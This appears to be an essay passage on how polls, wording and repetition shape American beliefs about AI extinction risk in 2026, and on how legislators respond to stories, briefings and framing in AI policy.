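A useful experiment would test one dismissive claim and one alarmist claim, each written both as a slogan and as a plain statement with its reasons. Four groups would each read one version, and a fifth, the control group, would read about something else. Everyone would then rate how true the claim is, estimate a probability and say which policies they support, and answer the same questions again some months later. With 1,000 people in each group, the experiment could detect differences of about 0.13 standard deviations between any two groups. The total of 5,000 people is fewer than half as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited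 for their three experiments on headlines.

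## What the polls of 2026 show

In September 2026, Americans heard an alarmist claim from inside an AI company and a dismissive one from their president, less than a week apart. The polls from that month can't replace the missing experiment, because nobody was randomly assigned to hear one message or the other, but the messages reached far more people than any researcher could recruit.

### A warning and a "hoax"

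On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his claim that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate of more than 10 per cent.

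Coxon's sentence is about what AI developers believe, so it could be true even if AI turned out to be harmless. A reader who remembers only "AI could kill us all" remembers the claim that is harder to support. Critics said that Anthropic and OpenAI were exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations. That doesn't explain Coxon's own motives well, since he left two months before his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Giving up the shares is evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show that he was right about the danger.

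The post had more than 100 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with similar warnings from Jan Leike when he left OpenAI in May 2024 (6.1 million views) and Mrinank Sharma when he left Anthropic in February 2026 (about 1 million). The argument had hardly changed, so a better argument can't explain the difference in reach. Lichtenberg suggests an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and so repeat it more, whether or not it is true.

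In July, after the Hugging Face break-in, Donald Trump told a reporter, "We're looking at controls" (Mitchell, *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls*, 2026). On Monday 14 September, he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and said the hoax was "That AI is going to take over, consume, and destroy the World" (RTL Today, *'I am the hoax buster'*, 2026).

The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports on a poll for Politico by Public First, which surveyed 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September, starting the day before Trump's posts and ending the day after. Seventeen per cent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 per cent called the risk "significant" and 26 per cent called it moderate. About half thought that AI leaders who warn of this danger believe what they say, while 26 per cent thought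 the warnings were marketing.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and want to slow development rather than stop it. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 38 per cent of adults were very concerned, and 35 per cent somewhat concerned, that future AI could threaten human survival. But 52 per cent worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent worried more about autonomous AI agents.

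Worry also rose in Britain, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which followed the same week of warnings. It was already high in December 2025, when 75 per cent of 1,287 British adults told YouGov they were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity.

### Did the warnings change minds?

YouGov has asked Americans for several years how concerned they are that AI will cause "the end of the human race". In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned. By September 2026, the figures were 61 per cent for liberals and 44 per cent for conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

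If each survey included about 300 liberals and 300 conservatives, chance could account for a change of about 8 points in either group. The 19-point rise among liberals is well beyond that. Among conservatives, there could have been a real rise or fall of several points that the surveys didn't show.

This pattern doesn't fit the simplest version of the fluency argument. Warnings about AI became much more familiar between 2023 and 2026, and in the climate experiments repetition made claims more believable to people who disagreed with them. Conservatives should have become more worried too. They may have heard fewer warnings, or they may also have heard more dismissals. In November 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of the technology on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025). If conservatives heard more dismissals, repetition could have affected both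 groups through different claims.

Concern probably fell before it rose. MarketingProfs reports that only 36 per cent of 1,110 adults were concerned in late 2024, which is below the 2023 figures for both liberals and conservatives.

In February 2026, YouGov asked whether people were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41 per cent were, including 46 per cent of Democrats. This may help date the rise in concern about AI among liberals. AI is a technology, so if people answered with strict consistency, no more than 46 per cent of Democrats were worried about AI in particular, and most of the rise among liberals came after that poll. But people don't answer that consistently, and the word "AI" may bring to mind dangers that "a technology" does not, as support theory predicts. Democrats and liberals are also overlapping but different groups.

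If the rise did come mostly in 2026, several things could have caused it:

- **The warnings.** Coxon's post and Hubinger's reply reached a huge audience. But Quinnipiac University Poll found that the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53 per cent in September, little changed since March. If the warnings had an effect, it was on beliefs about extinction and not on that broader judgment.
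- **Real incidents.** The Hugging Face break-in became public in July, and people may have changed their minds because of what had happened rather than how anyone described it.
- **More capable AI.** People who use better systems may find dangerous ones easier to believe in. Figures from Pew Research Center (2026) count against a simple version of this. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in the summer of 2023, then stayed between 50 and 52 per cent until June 2026, while the systems improved enormously.
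- **Party cues.** People often take their view of an unfamiliar subject from politicians they trust, and may move away from those they distrust. Liberals could have grown more worried partly because Trump's administration was promoting AI.

Lichtenberg also points to the backlash against data centres. Several pollsters found that public opinion turned against the centres in February and March 2026. People angry about electricity bills may be more willing to believe the worst about AI companies.

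The party gap existed before Trump's "hoax" posts, so they can't have created it. Pew's party figures for June come from *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), an Our World in Data comparison of five surveys. The last row comes from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), and the other figures come from the polls described above.

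| What people said | Interviews in 2026 | Left | Right | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race | February–March | 46% of Democrats | 37% of Republicans | 9 |
| More concerned than excited about AI | June | 56% of Democrats | 49% of Republicans | 7 |
| At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 13–15 September | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters | 10 |
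| Concerned about AI ending humanity | September | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives | 17 |
| The risks of AI are very serious | 18–21 September | 53% of Democrats | 29% of Republicans | 24 |

The gap seems to widen after the posts, but each row is based on a different question, and the last includes only people who chose a strong answer. Sixty per cent of Trump's voters saw at least a moderate risk during the days when he was calling it a hoax, so some of them evidently disagreed with him. Clearer Thinking found no significant link between politics and overall concern about AI, but averaging many worries could hide a gap on one of them.

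### Data that would separate the explanations

Most of these polls question new people each time, so nobody can tell who changed their mind. A panel is more useful because it interviews the same people repeatedly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) ran one in two rounds, from 17 February to 20 March and from 16 June to 19 July. The second round ended two days before OpenAI announced the break-in, which makes it a good baseline.

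A third round in August would have measured the effect of the incident before Coxon resigned. If worry had already risen by then, mostly among people who had heard of the break-in, the September warnings couldn't have caused that rise. A round between 9 and 13 September would have measured the effect of the warnings without that of the "hoax" posts, and one later in the month could have shown whether Republicans became less worried while independents did not. If improvements in AI were the cause, worry should have risen more gradually, and perhaps most among people who use AI often.

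Public First could try a rougher version with its existing data by comparing Trump voters who answered on 13 September with those who answered on the 15th. It would need to check that the two groups were otherwise alike, because people who reply early may differ from those who reply late. Britain is another possible comparison, because people there heard the same warnings but few look to Trump for a party line. If the British left and right became worried at the same rate, party cues would be a better explanation of the American split.

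None of this would isolate the effect of fluency. A panel survey might show that Coxon's post changed minds, but not whether the same argument in clumsier words would have changed fewer.

### How a question can shape the answer

Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" The words "could" and "potentially" make it easy to express concern. One person may be very concerned because extinction seems likely, and another because it would be terrible, however unlikely. Roser infers that the 73 per cent who were concerned believe there is a risk. That is fair if a risk of one in a thousand counts, but the figure doesn't show that most Americans expect AI to threaten human survival.

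Asking directly about a danger also brings it to mind. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), a survey of 1,099 Americans that ended on 2 April, people could tick any feelings they had about advances in AI. Forty-seven per cent ticked "concerned" and 23 per cent "scared". Fewer people ticked concern of any kind about AI in April than told Quinnipiac in September that they were concerned about human survival. The events of the summer may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

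The figures for AI are much lower when polls ask people to choose among dangers, since a person can worry about AI and still put several others ahead of it. In 2016, when YouGov asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, 5 per cent chose robots or AI. YouGov (2023) reported a sudden rise of ten points after that year's warnings, but the share was still far below the 75 per cent who were concerned when YouGov asked about AI alone. When Americans answered a similar question for YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 55 per cent chose nuclear war.

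#### Agreeing with a quotation

Some pollsters read out a statement and ask whether people agree. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that nearly six in ten people in Britain agree with Amodei's 2025 forecast that AI could wipe out half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Few of them can have come up with those figures themselves. The question gave them a complete forecast with a famous name attached and asked only for a yes or no. Some people also tend to agree with whatever a pollster reads to them. Headlines about the result then publicize the forecast again.

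Pollsters can check whether people are agreeing with every statement by including some that point in opposite directions. King's College London (2026) did this in an April survey of 2,000 people. Forty-one per cent agreed that AI has more disadvantages than advantages, and 39 per cent disagreed that it is positive for humanity. If people had agreed with everything, far fewer would have rejected the second statement. The general pessimism is therefore probably real, but this result doesn't show whether people believe Amodei's precise forecast about jobs. A better test would give half the sample that forecast and the other half an equally polished prediction that most of those jobs will survive.

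#### The missing middle

Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited about AI, and 37 per cent did. Another 52 per cent were more concerned than excited, and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. In March, Quinnipiac asked 1,397 adults whether AI would do more good or more harm in their daily lives, without offering a middle answer. Thirty-four per cent chose good and 55 per cent chose harm. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones by almost six to one in Pew's survey, but only 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's.

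Roser concludes that wording matters but that more Americans are negative than positive however pollsters ask. Roser is right about the direction, but the size of the majority differs greatly between these polls. Pew's middle option doesn't explain all of the difference. If the people who chose it had split evenly, Pew's result would have been about 71 to 28, still more negative than Quinnipiac's. The questions also differed, as Pew asked about people's feelings and Quinnipiac asked about the effects they expected.

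When a poll question has no middle option, people with mixed feelings are counted as supporters or opponents. This can make a mostly undecided public look divided into two camps.

#### Ranges that suggest a normal answer

People also look for clues in the answer options. In a German experiment from 1985, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people how much television they watched each day. When the options ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", 16 per cent reported watching more than two and a half hours. When the lowest option was "up to two and a half hours", 38 per cent reported watching more than that. People seem to have assumed that the middle of the list was typical and placed themselves near it.

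Few people have already settled on a figure for the chance that AI will end humanity, so the answer options should influence them even more. A list from "less than 0.1 per cent" to "more than 5 per cent" makes 10 per cent look extreme, while one with steps of 20 points makes it look cautious. Even the choice between a slider and buttons affected how often people revised their estimates in AI Impacts' polls. Estimates are therefore easier to interpret when people type their own number, although many will then type 50 to mean "no idea".

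Poll results also depend on who answers. Roser left out polls of opt-in panels, which anyone can join, and cites one such poll in which 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the question to people it had recruited at random, the figure was 3 per cent. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, so its trends are more trustworthy than its exact percentages, because they compare polls done the same way. Careless answers distort results most when few people sincerely hold a view, which is a reason to be wary of Public First's finding that 17 per cent said destruction was "almost certain".

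### Belief that guides action

The magazine *The Argument* polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 per cent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent listed AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction by AI was likely but didn't list AI.

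That leaves about 2 per cent of voters who both expected extinction and put AI in their top two, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, about one in eighteen put AI in their top two. These shares are approximate because the published figures are rounded, but expecting extinction seems to have made very little difference to how people ranked AI.

Many philosophers think that believing something partly consists in being ready to act on it. Someone who says a flood is coming but leaves the carpets on the ground floor may not believe it, at least not in the ordinary way. On this view, many of the 27 per cent were not reporting an ordinary belief. They may have been expressing dislike of AI companies, whose leaders 74 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents trusted little or not at all. They may also have made up an opinion on the spot. A wrong answer has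 no consequences for the respondent, and a catchy warning they had recently heard could easily determine what they said.

The opposing argument is that an issue's rank measures its priority, which also depends on what voters think can be done. A voter may expect extinction and still put the cost of living first because no candidate offers a credible way to prevent extinction. Fortune (2026) complains that Coxon's post gave the public little to do, since its main appeal was to other AI researchers. It is also hard to act on a sincere belief when nobody knows when the danger will come. Many people who live on an earthquake fault, for example, accept that a large earthquake is coming but still haven't fixed their bookcases to the wall.

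Support for regulation doesn't show that a belief about extinction is guiding anyone. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 per cent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 30 per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. But agreeing to a policy in a poll is as easy as agreeing that extinction is likely, and Engagious found that such support needn't depend on fear of a catastrophe.

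Jain thinks such beliefs may become important suddenly. He compares them to opinion on abortion, where polls didn't show how badly Republicans would suffer until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. The Argument ran its poll before the Hugging Face break-in became public, so repeating the poll would test his idea. If people who expect extinction have since become much more likely than others to put AI among their top issues, then the belief was real in June but did not yet affect their priorities.

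Researchers could run a stricter test by paying participants a few dollars, letting them donate some of it to work on AI safety, and checking whether those who call extinction likely give more than others who distrust AI companies just as much. Without such a test, the safest reading is that most of the 27 per cent hold the belief weakly. If so, a fluent warning could raise that figure considerably while leaving the 6 per cent almost unchanged.

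## How lawmakers respond to stories and expert information

Few voters rank AI among their top issues, but legislators have to vote on AI bills whether or not the subject interests them. Most rely on what other people tell them about it.

### What got legislators to click

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, compared stories with expert information in an experiment on US state legislators. In late 2021, working with an AI think tank, they randomly sent one of six emails to each of about 7,300 legislative offices. Each email contained a story, expert information with a fact sheet or, for the control group, only background on the think tank. Each type had two versions, one about economic and international competition and one about ethics. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Every email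 also invited the office to a webinar.

Stories raised engagement by 34 per cent over the control email, and expert information by 28 per cent. An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar or attended it. Schiff and Schiff conclude that the two approaches worked equally well. If a tenth of the control offices engaged and each kind of email went to a third of all offices, the rates would be 13.4 per cent for stories and 12.8 per cent for expert information, a gap smaller than its margin of error of about 1.9 points either way. The competition and ethics versions also did equally well, whichever party the legislator belonged to.

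Schiff and Schiff measured attention, although their summary for general readers calls stories "at least as persuasive as expert information". People may click on a story because they doubt it. The clicks may also have come from staff rather than lawmakers. Legislatures with more staff and resources engaged more, as one would expect if staff handle the email. The control email linked only to the think tank's website, so part of the increase may reflect having something about AI to click on.

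The experiment took place a year before ChatGPT appeared and well before AI agents were widely used. Offices in states that had not yet passed a law on AI engaged more with the emails than other offices did. The same emails might therefore attract less interest now that the subject is familiar.

### A story that didn't persuade

*When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) measured opinions rather than clicks, though on childcare rather than AI. The researchers surveyed 623 state legislators in late 2019. One group read a 671-word story about Alisha and Jason, a Denver couple who couldn't find good, affordable childcare. A second group read the case for state support without any characters, a third read that case with a shorter story, and a control group read nothing.

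On a seven-point scale, legislators who read the full story supported the policies 0.27 points less than the control group did. This difference could be due to chance, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.7 to a rise of about 0.15, so the story is unlikely to have increased support much. Its readers also said they were less likely to promote the policies, for example by introducing them for debate (a fall of 0.36, *p* = 0.044). Winett and colleagues call this a backfire effect, but the evidence for harm is thin because the result is only just statistically significant and they tested several outcomes. The plain argument made no difference to support.

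The same story and argument had increased support among the general public that autumn. Winett and colleagues suggest that legislators had often debated childcare already and had records to defend, and that people who use stories to win votes may be wary of other people's stories. Republicans' support for the policies was almost three points lower than Democrats', a far larger difference than any message produced.

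Testing a message about AI on voters may not show how legislators will respond to it. Engagious' account of the Hugging Face break-in impressed its focus groups, for example, but legislators could react quite differently. Few legislators had a record on AI to defend in 2021, but they will have more of one with every AI bill they vote on.

### Briefings on real bills

In 1971 the Texas House of Representatives unanimously commended Albert DeSalvo, better known as the Boston Strangler, for his "unconventional techniques involving population control and applied psychology". The resolution's sponsor had meant it as a prank. Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, uses the story to introduce the problem that legislators often vote on things they haven't had time to study. Members had little reason to check this resolution, though, because a commendation has no consequences.

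Zelizer tested what happens when legislators get information. In a state he does not name, a staff member from the legislature's veterans' caucus gave 76 representatives individual briefings on bills to help veterans. Each representative heard about four bills, chosen at random from 16. The staff member explained the problem, the current law and the likely cost, and handed over a short written report, but did not endorse any of the bills.

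Representatives cosponsored 13.5 per cent of the bills they had heard about in a briefing and 8.1 per cent of the others. Zelizer (2018) reports this as a 60 per cent increase in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, the published version of the study. The absolute difference is about five extra cosponsorships per hundred bills explained. Cosponsoring a bill is a much stronger sign of support than clicking on a link, because it puts the legislator's name on a public position.

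One of the 16 bills contained a serious drafting error, which the sponsor corrected before the vote. Representatives briefed on the bill were 16 percentage points less likely to cosponsor it than those who weren't, and 17 points less likely to vote for it. This suggests the briefings helped them judge the bill, since a briefing that only made bills familiar should have raised support for the flawed one too. But because the error was gone by the time of the vote, they may have been acting on old information, or they may have suspected other mistakes. Zelizer also singled out this bill after the fact, and neither difference is statistically significant on the usual two-sided test.

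The briefings also did little to bring opponents together, since they mainly affected representatives who had often cosponsored the same sponsor's other bills. Zelizer doubts that a one-page report would change a US senator's position on a famous and divisive law such as Obamacare. The briefings had little competition, because bills for veterans are popular and none of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans. A briefing on AI agents would face much more competition.

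Zelizer's other experiments suggest that legislators take many of their positions from colleagues. If so, a persuasive briefing could influence members who never heard it. They would be relying on a colleague's judgment of the argument, even if the colleague had misjudged it because it was well told.

### Are politicians harder to sway?

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave decision tasks to politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and concluded in *Nonrepresentative Representatives* that the politicians were at least as prone to common errors as other citizens. Experience in making public decisions may therefore not make politicians less sensitive to wording than voters.

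One task was a classic problem from Tversky and Kahneman, in which people choose between two ways of fighting a disease. One has a certain result and the other is a gamble. Some people read about the lives each option would save, and others about the lives it would lose, though the outcomes are the same. The results appear in *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*:

| Who chose the gamble | Lives saved | Lives lost | Difference (points) |
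|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians (154) | 41% | 80% | 39 |
| Citizens (1,557) | 36% | 71% | 35 |

The wording had a large effect on both groups, and the four-point difference between them could easily be chance. Politicians can therefore reach different decisions about the same facts when the wording changes. A legislator might likewise be more willing to gamble on an untested AI policy after hearing how many jobs the safe option would lose than after hearing how many it would save. The result doesn't test the effect of fluency, because neither version is obviously easier to read.

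Sheffer and colleagues also report that politicians are more likely than citizens to keep spending on a project because they have already lost money on it. They described a government loan programme that had returned less than officials had promised and would need another $100 million to continue. Eighty-four per cent of politicians voted to continue it, compared with 71 per cent of citizens. But officials in the story predicted that continuing would recover both the new money and the earlier loss, which was $50 million in one version and $200 million in another. Anyone who believed them had a good reason to continue, regardless of past spending. Politicians were also no more willing to continue when the loss was larger, as they should have been if the lost money was driving their decision. The result may therefore reflect greater trust in official forecasts, which would have different implications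 for AI.

A wider comparison gave a similar result to the disease problem. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, describe Kertzer's review of experiments on both political elites and ordinary citizens. The effects differed significantly between the two groups in only 19 of 162 comparisons. Some of the other comparisons may have missed real differences, particularly where few politicians took part. Still, when nobody has tested legislators, results from the public are a reasonable first guess about them, though the childcare story shows that the guess can be wrong.

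### How AI became a party matter

In the childcare survey, party mattered more than any message, but legislators' early views on AI differed little by party. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislative offices in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022. Seventy-six per cent of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern. Almost two-thirds of all respondents wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties.

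Only about 2 per cent of those invited took part, and they may have been unusually interested in AI. The survey also included about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, too few to reliably detect a 15-point gap between the parties. But on more specific questions, the parties differed by more than chance would explain. Sixty-seven per cent of Democrats preferred formal government regulation to looser oversight, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans. Fifty-one per cent of Democrats and 18 per cent of Republicans thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits.

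Jacobson and colleagues also studied how AI laws passed in three states:

| Law | What it did | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Opened to the public the workings of tools that assess defendants before trial | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Required employers to get applicants' consent before using AI on video interviews | Both parties in favour |
| Illinois, 2021 | Required some employers using AI in hiring to report applicants' race | Some Republicans against |
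| Colorado, 2021 | Required insurers to test their systems for discrimination | Along party lines |
| Colorado, 2022 | Paused purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools | Some Republicans in favour |

In Idaho, the bill's supporters first argued that the tools could be racially biased. When some legislators and witnesses objected, the supporters talked instead about the need to see inside the "black box", a metaphor not associated with either party. The bill then passed with no votes against it.

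The metaphor may not be the only reason the bill won votes, because the bill had changed as well. The first version required proof that the tools were free of bias, and the final one required only openness. The weaker requirement, rather than the better phrase, may have persuaded some legislators. The American Bail Coalition, which represents bail insurers, had also helped to draft the bill. Its members lose business when courts release people without bail, which the tools might have encouraged. The people who found the phrase had a stake in the result, though the demand for openness may still have been reasonable.

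The other cases mix wording and content in the same way. Illinois moved from telling applicants about AI to collecting data on race. In Colorado, the insurance bill set insurers against civil rights and consumer groups, whereas six academics supported the facial recognition bill and only two witnesses opposed it. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that respected academics helped win over Republicans, but the two bills differed in so many ways that this remains a guess. They also chose only bills that became law, which leaves out any that party conflict killed.

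Early agreement about AI may have been partly an illusion. Nearly everyone (96 per cent) supported managing AI carefully, but that phrase is so broad that a legislator could accept it while opposing every actual rule. Broad phrases are easy to understand and agree with, and disagreement appears when somebody has to write down who must do what.

By 2025, legislators were also getting clearer signals from their parties. Jacobson and colleagues quote Vance telling a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. Trump's "hoax" remark in 2026 was a stronger signal, and it was about the danger itself. Unlike in 2021, a Republican legislator who finds a warning convincing now has to weigh it against the party leader's position. None of the state laws in the table concerned AI systems escaping human control, so they offer only indirect evidence about how legislators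 will divide on that issue.

### Does the public's framing reach Congress?

Legislators might also pick up their way of talking about AI from the public. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared 4.9 million public tweets about AI with 1,477 by members of Congress from 2017 to 2019, using keywords to sort the tweets by whether they mentioned innovation, ethics or international competition.

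In weeks when the public tweeted more about AI, Congress did too. A rise of one standard deviation in public tweets went with about 1.5 more tweets from Congress, or 22 per cent above its usual level. The increase was 20 per cent for innovation, 13 per cent for ethics and 4 per cent for competition, but only the increase for innovation was statistically significant. Schiff concludes that the public has no special influence on how much Congress talks about the ethics of AI.

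That conclusion is fair, but the data don't rule out public influence on the subject. The margin of error for ethics runs from a fall of about 5 per cent to a rise of about 31 per cent, so the true effect could be as large as the one for innovation. The link for AI in general also doesn't prove that the public influenced lawmakers, because a big news story could have drawn the attention of both groups in the same week. However, a second analysis, which looked at earlier weeks, also found that public attention came first.

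Ethics grew from almost nothing to about half of Congress's tweets on AI during those three years, while its share of the public's tweets rose only from 5 or 6 per cent to 8 per cent. Members of Congress must have got much of their interest in ethics from sources other than the public, perhaps experts, campaigners or the press. People who use AI hashtags are also an unrepresentative sample of the public, and tweets from members of Congress measure belief no better than clicks do.

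### Evidence that a legislator changed position

The Idaho hearings include a more direct sign of influence. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union told legislators about a lawsuit over the state's own use of an algorithm in decisions about Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. According to Jacobson and colleagues, this interested legislators who were already on record as opposing the bill. The example was real, local and expensive to ignore. It was also an easy story to follow, so it is impossible to say how much of its effect came from the evidence rather than the way it was told. The bill was later weakened, which may have done more to win their votes.

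A campaign group's report that it met fifty legislators and alarmed many of them would be weaker evidence. The meetings would be easy to confirm, but the alarm would be harder to verify, because politicians are practised at sounding concerned and the group would want to believe them. The evidence would be stronger if a legislator who had publicly dismissed the danger later cosponsored a bill to contain AI agents and gave the briefing as the reason.

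Even a public statement can be a poor guide to a politician's views if it comes straight after an incident. Trump's "hoax" posts in September showed that his July remark about controls was not a sign that he feared an AI takeover.

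## What readers and listeners can do

Voters and legislators have little control over how often they encounter a claim about AI or how well it is phrased, but they have some control over what they do when they first encounter it. Experiments suggest that this first response matters more than how hard they try later.

### Judging a claim when it is new

Bell and colleagues found that repetition made product claims more believable among 527 participants who had at first only read the claims. In a companion experiment, another 519 people from the same online panel rated how true each claim was as they read it. When they later rated a mix of old and new claims, they found the old ones no more believable than the new.

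Knowledge can't explain this, because the brands were invented. Bell and colleagues suggest that people sometimes remember their first verdict and rely on it instead of on how easy the claim feels. But the two tasks were in separate experiments, so participants weren't randomly assigned to judge the claims or just read them.

Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020), in *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth*, did assign people at random, to rate statements either for interest or for truth. They focused on false statements, such as "The largest ocean on Earth is the Atlantic", and checked afterwards which correct answers each person knew. In the last of their four experiments, 89 students rated old and new statements for truth two days later, on a scale from 1 to 6:

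| First task | Did the student know the correct answer? | New falsehoods | Repeated falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate interest | Yes | 2.67 | 2.87 |
| Rate interest | No | 3.96 | 4.10 |
| Rate truth | Yes | 2.61 | 2.52 |
| Rate truth | No | 3.91 | 4.08 |

Judging truth at the start protected students only when they knew the answer. It probably made them check the statement against their knowledge before the statement became familiar. Students who had first rated how interesting the statement was had the same knowledge, but they seem to have relied partly on familiarity when it was repeated. The early check takes little time. In the first experiment, people took an average of 5.6 seconds to rate a statement for truth and 4.1 seconds to rate it for interest.

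The two sets of results conflict, because Bell and colleagues' participants were protected without any relevant knowledge. Brashier and colleagues told people not to worry about matching their earlier ratings, which may have made them less likely to stick to a first verdict. In Ye and colleagues' review, the average effect was small (0.10) but not zero when people judged truth at first exposure. In two experiments with 575 people, reported in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, Calvillo and Smelter (2020) also found a smaller effect for news headlines. The protection may not last. Bell and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the illusory truth effect returned after a week.

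Wanting to be right doesn't seem to be enough to prevent the illusory truth effect. Nieman Lab's *Paying people to be more mindful of the truth* (2021) describes experiments in which Brashier offered people a $1 bonus for accuracy. The bonus made no difference, even in an experiment where she repeatedly reminded people of it. *The Role of Motivation and Prior Knowledge in the Illusory Truth Effect* reports that a motivational message also failed, even when people had the knowledge they needed.

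Readers can also turn a claim into a question. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025), in *“Questioning” the truth effect*, showed 100 people little-known facts and falsehoods either as statements or as questions, such as "Are the largest lithium deposits in the world located in Bolivia?" Repetition made the statements seem much truer (*d* = 0.87) but had no clear effect on the questions (*d* = 0.24). Two larger experiments found that questions greatly reduced the effect but didn't remove it. In one of them, the benefit remained when people saw questions first and statements later. A reader who turns "AI agents can't escape" into "Can AI agents escape?" and then hears the original claim again would be in a similar position.

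These methods work best on claims a reader hasn't heard before. Many people have heard for years that AI will escape human control, or that it never could, and can no longer judge those claims as if they were new.

### Warnings and the cost of suspicion

Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020), in *Only Half of What I’ll Tell You is True*, tested a simple warning that some or half of the trivia claims people were about to see were false. Across three experiments with 906 people, participants called about half of the new claims true, with or without a warning. The percentages below are for repeated claims:

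| Time between reading and test | No warning | Warning only before the test | Warning before reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three to six days | 70% | not tested | 60% |
| Twenty minutes | 78% | 80% | 65% |
| Twenty minutes | not tested | 76% | 61% |

In the last two experiments, people warned before reading were warned again before the test. The early warning cut the effect of repetition by about half, while a warning only before the test did not reduce it. Jalbert and colleagues suggest that a warned reader thinks of alternatives while reading. Someone who sees "Biking is the first event in a triathlon" may wonder whether swimming comes first, and then remember that possibility on seeing the claim again.

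A more thorough late warning may work better. Jalbert and colleagues cite a study by Nadarevic and Aßfalg in which explaining the illusory truth effect in detail and telling people how to resist it modestly reduced the effect, even when the warning came just before the test. This result is more relevant to claims about AI that people have already heard.

The early warnings removed some of the extra belief that repetition had given to both true and false claims, so they did not improve discernment. Trusting repeated claims less made sense in the experiment, where half of the claims were false, but it could do harm elsewhere.

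In Pfänder and Altay's meta-analysis, which converted ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, true news averaged 0.60 and false news 0.36. A perfect judge would rate true news 1 and false news 0, so people underrated true news by 0.40, slightly more than they overrated false news (0.36).

Suppose a general warning lowers every rating by 0.10. If half of the stories are true, the average error stays at 0.38. If nine in ten are true, it rises from about 0.40 to 0.48, because the warning lowers the ratings of far more true stories than false ones. Nobody knows what share of claims about AI agents is true, so readers have reason to avoid both blanket suspicion and blanket trust.

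A general warning may also reinforce the doubts people already have about news that favours the other political side. Someone who thinks AI companies exaggerate the danger may take "be sceptical" as advice to doubt Amodei but not Huang.

### Does knowing better help?

*Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, a 2015 paper by Lisa Fazio and colleagues, concluded that people sometimes judge whether a claim is true by how easy it is to process, even when they have the right answer in memory. Psychologists now disagree about that conclusion.

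The dispute is about which comes first. Let *k* be the chance that a person can retrieve the right answer, and *e* the chance that a repeated statement feels so easy that they would call it true on that basis. If people consult their knowledge first, ease matters only when they don't know the answer. Their discernment, on the simplest measure, is then *k*, however often they have heard the statements. If ease comes first, it can pre-empt knowledge, and discernment falls to

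(1 − *e*) × *k*.

With *k* = 0.8 and *e* = 0.25, discernment would stay at 0.8 in the first case and fall to 0.6 in the second. In the second case, repetition would therefore make informed people both more trusting and worse at telling true from false.

The 2015 results favoured the model in which ease comes first. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) reanalysed them along with later data, allowing that recognising a true statement might be easier than refuting a false one. The two models then explained the existing data about equally well. A new experiment with 198 people added absurd falsehoods. Repetition affected these less (*d* = 0.17) than plausible falsehoods (0.25) or true statements (0.37), and only the model in which knowledge comes first fitted the results.

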